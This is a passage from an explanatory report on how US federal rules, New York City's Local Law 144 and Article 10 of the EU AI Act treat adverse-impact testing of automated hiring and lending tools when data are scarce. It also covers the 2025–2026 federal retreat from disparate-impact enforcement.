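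Under Section 4D, a ratio below four fifths may not count as adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 majority applicants and one of five minority applicants. The ratio is 0.4, but if group had no effect on hiring, minority applicants would do at least this badly about a quarter of the time. One more minority hire would raise the ratio to 0.8.

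The exception lets an employer suspend judgement about a difference while it gathers evidence, but it is not a general permission to wait. When results suggest adverse impact but the numbers are too small to be reliable, agencies may look at results over a longer period, or from similar use elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and employs fewer people from a group than expected from the group's share of the labour market, agencies may infer adverse impact from the missing records, which gives employers a strong reason to gather evidence. The exception concerns the number of applicants tested, not the number of examples used to train a model.

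Other provisions cover employers that can't yet show their method predicts job performance. The interim-use clause, alongside the Code of Federal Regulations' *Use of selection procedures which have not been validated* (2014), comes closest to the 2018 advice. An employer may keep using a method that isn't yet fully supported by evidence of validity if it already has substantial evidence and, where feasible, has a study under way that should supply the rest within a reasonable time. If the study fails to show validity, the employer can't use the clause as a defence.

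Sometimes a study is not feasible, for example because there are too few people to study. Under the guidance, an employer using a formal, scored method with an adverse impact should then change the method to eliminate the impact, or justify the method in some other way under federal law, rather than wait for more data.

The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers To Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) asks for impact calculations only for groups that make up at least about 2% of the relevant labour force, workforce or applicants, although employers must keep records on smaller groups too. It doesn't require separate calculations for combinations such as Black women, on the theory that a method neutral by race and by sex is unlikely to disadvantage a combination of them. In the face audits, the programs' errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women, which gives reason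 to doubt that theory.

### What American agencies did after the 2025 order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026), the order's aim is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". It directs federal agencies and doesn't change Title VII.

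The EEOC then decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact (Epstein Becker Green, *The Death of Disparate Impact*). Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic appointee, denounced the agency's new enforcement plan, citing employers' growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases". On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional.

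Other agencies have moved in the same direction. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring rules, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. The Education Department abandoned its disparate-impact standard for schools in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, partly because it says liability without proof of intent in effect makes companies take race into account (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). A final rule in the Federal Register (2026), scheduled for publication on 21 August, rescinded regulations that required federal contractors to take affirmative action.

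The EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rescission of the Guidelines in November 2026, taking effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the rescission to the White House for review. On the projected timetable, the small-numbers clause is still part of the regulations at the end of 2026, but the main federal agency that applied it no longer investigates such cases.

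Employers remain liable. As Crowell & Moring note, the Justice Department's opinion doesn't have the force of law. The National Law Review adds that workers can still sue under Title VII and that states can enforce their own laws. Withdrawing the Guidelines would remove the standard method for proving that a selection procedure is justified, but employers would still have to prove it. Courts may still find the old validation principles persuasive, so an employer that discards its records could lose its best defence.

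The changes could also reduce the evidence available to everyone. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports in which larger employers list their staff by job category, race and sex, along with the related record-keeping rules. A separate plan would end the duty to keep the records needed to analyse selection methods by group. The agency earlier estimated that the annual reports take 5.2 million hours and cost about $273 million a year. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* points out that such data can help both sides in a discrimination case. An employer that waits for more evidence about a gap needs to keep the records that would provide it.

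### Limits on how an American firm may intervene

The law also restricts early intervention. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited American employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, so they can't lawfully adjust test thresholds by group the way a lender can in a worked example.

Firms can still look for a model that is about as accurate and disadvantages fewer people. Under the Guidelines, employers choosing between two substantially equally valid methods should use the one with less adverse impact. Black and colleagues describe such a search in lending. In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to investigate Upstart's model. The investigators found a legally relevant difference in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They ruled out techniques that use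 race to change a model's behaviour, partly because those might break fair-lending law. They then trained models on different combinations of variables and measured the impact of each.

The investigators found a less discriminatory alternative to Upstart's model, but it performed somewhat worse. Relman Colfax considered the loss acceptable, though nobody has settled how large a loss the law permits. The search also took so long that Upstart had updated its model before the investigation ended. Black and colleagues argue that looking for the cause of the disparity first would be faster than trying combinations blindly, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the Upstart case.

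This kind of search is also harder for a firm with little data, which may be unable to show that two models are equally accurate. With 400 test cases, for example, an error rate of 15% has a margin of error of about 3.5 points either way. Collecting better data and improving predictions for everyone probably carry less legal risk than a correction based on race, but may take longer.

### New York City's 2% rule

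New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools within a year before use, and the employer must publish a summary of the results. Auditors compare selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these. Comparing combinations can reveal a problem for Black women that the federal calculation would miss.

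Under the city's implementing rules, an auditor may exclude a category that makes up less than 2% of the audit data from the comparison. The summary must still give the auditor's justification, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate. The exclusion lets employers avoid publishing ratios based on a few people, but a category's share of the data is a poor measure of how reliable its ratio is. An auditor may exclude a group of 1,900 from an audit of 100,000 applicants, even though the group is large enough for a precise estimate. If there are only 200 applicants, the auditor must include a group of five, although a single decision changes its selection rate by 20 points.

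Under Local Law 144, an employer can't postpone the audit because its own data are scarce. If there are too few historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data, and the summary must explain why. An employer that has never used the tool may rely on an audit based on other employers' data. The law sets no maximum gap and doesn't require the employer to correct one, so it lets an employer that publishes a bad ratio keep using the tool. The published figure could still help someone sue under other laws.

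### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further for systems it classifies as high-risk, including many used for hiring and assessing creditworthiness. Article 10 requires the training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data's statistical properties must suit the people the system will be used on. Providers must examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them, and identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

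The Act is the only one of these texts that directly regulates training data. It sets no minimum number of records, and "sufficiently representative" is open to interpretation. Whether a provider with 1,000 examples, 100 of them from a minority, meets the requirement might depend on whether those 100 support accurate predictions. But a provider that finds a likely source of discrimination must take measures to address it before putting the system on the market. Those measures can include collecting more data, which is Chen and colleagues' preferred remedy, but the provider can't deploy the system in the meantime with the problem unaddressed.

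Article 10 also deals with part of the surveillance objection. To detect and correct bias, a provider may exceptionally process sensitive data such as ethnicity, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. These safeguards limit what happens to the data after collection, but they don't address Cooper's complaint that one group may have to supply more data.

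The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk obligations. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit. The postponement would give providers more time to find representative data, but people affected by systems already in use would wait longer for protection. A provider has to check the Act's current timetable to know when Article 10 applies to it. The Commission also proposed extending the permission to process sensitive data for bias correction beyond high-risk systems.
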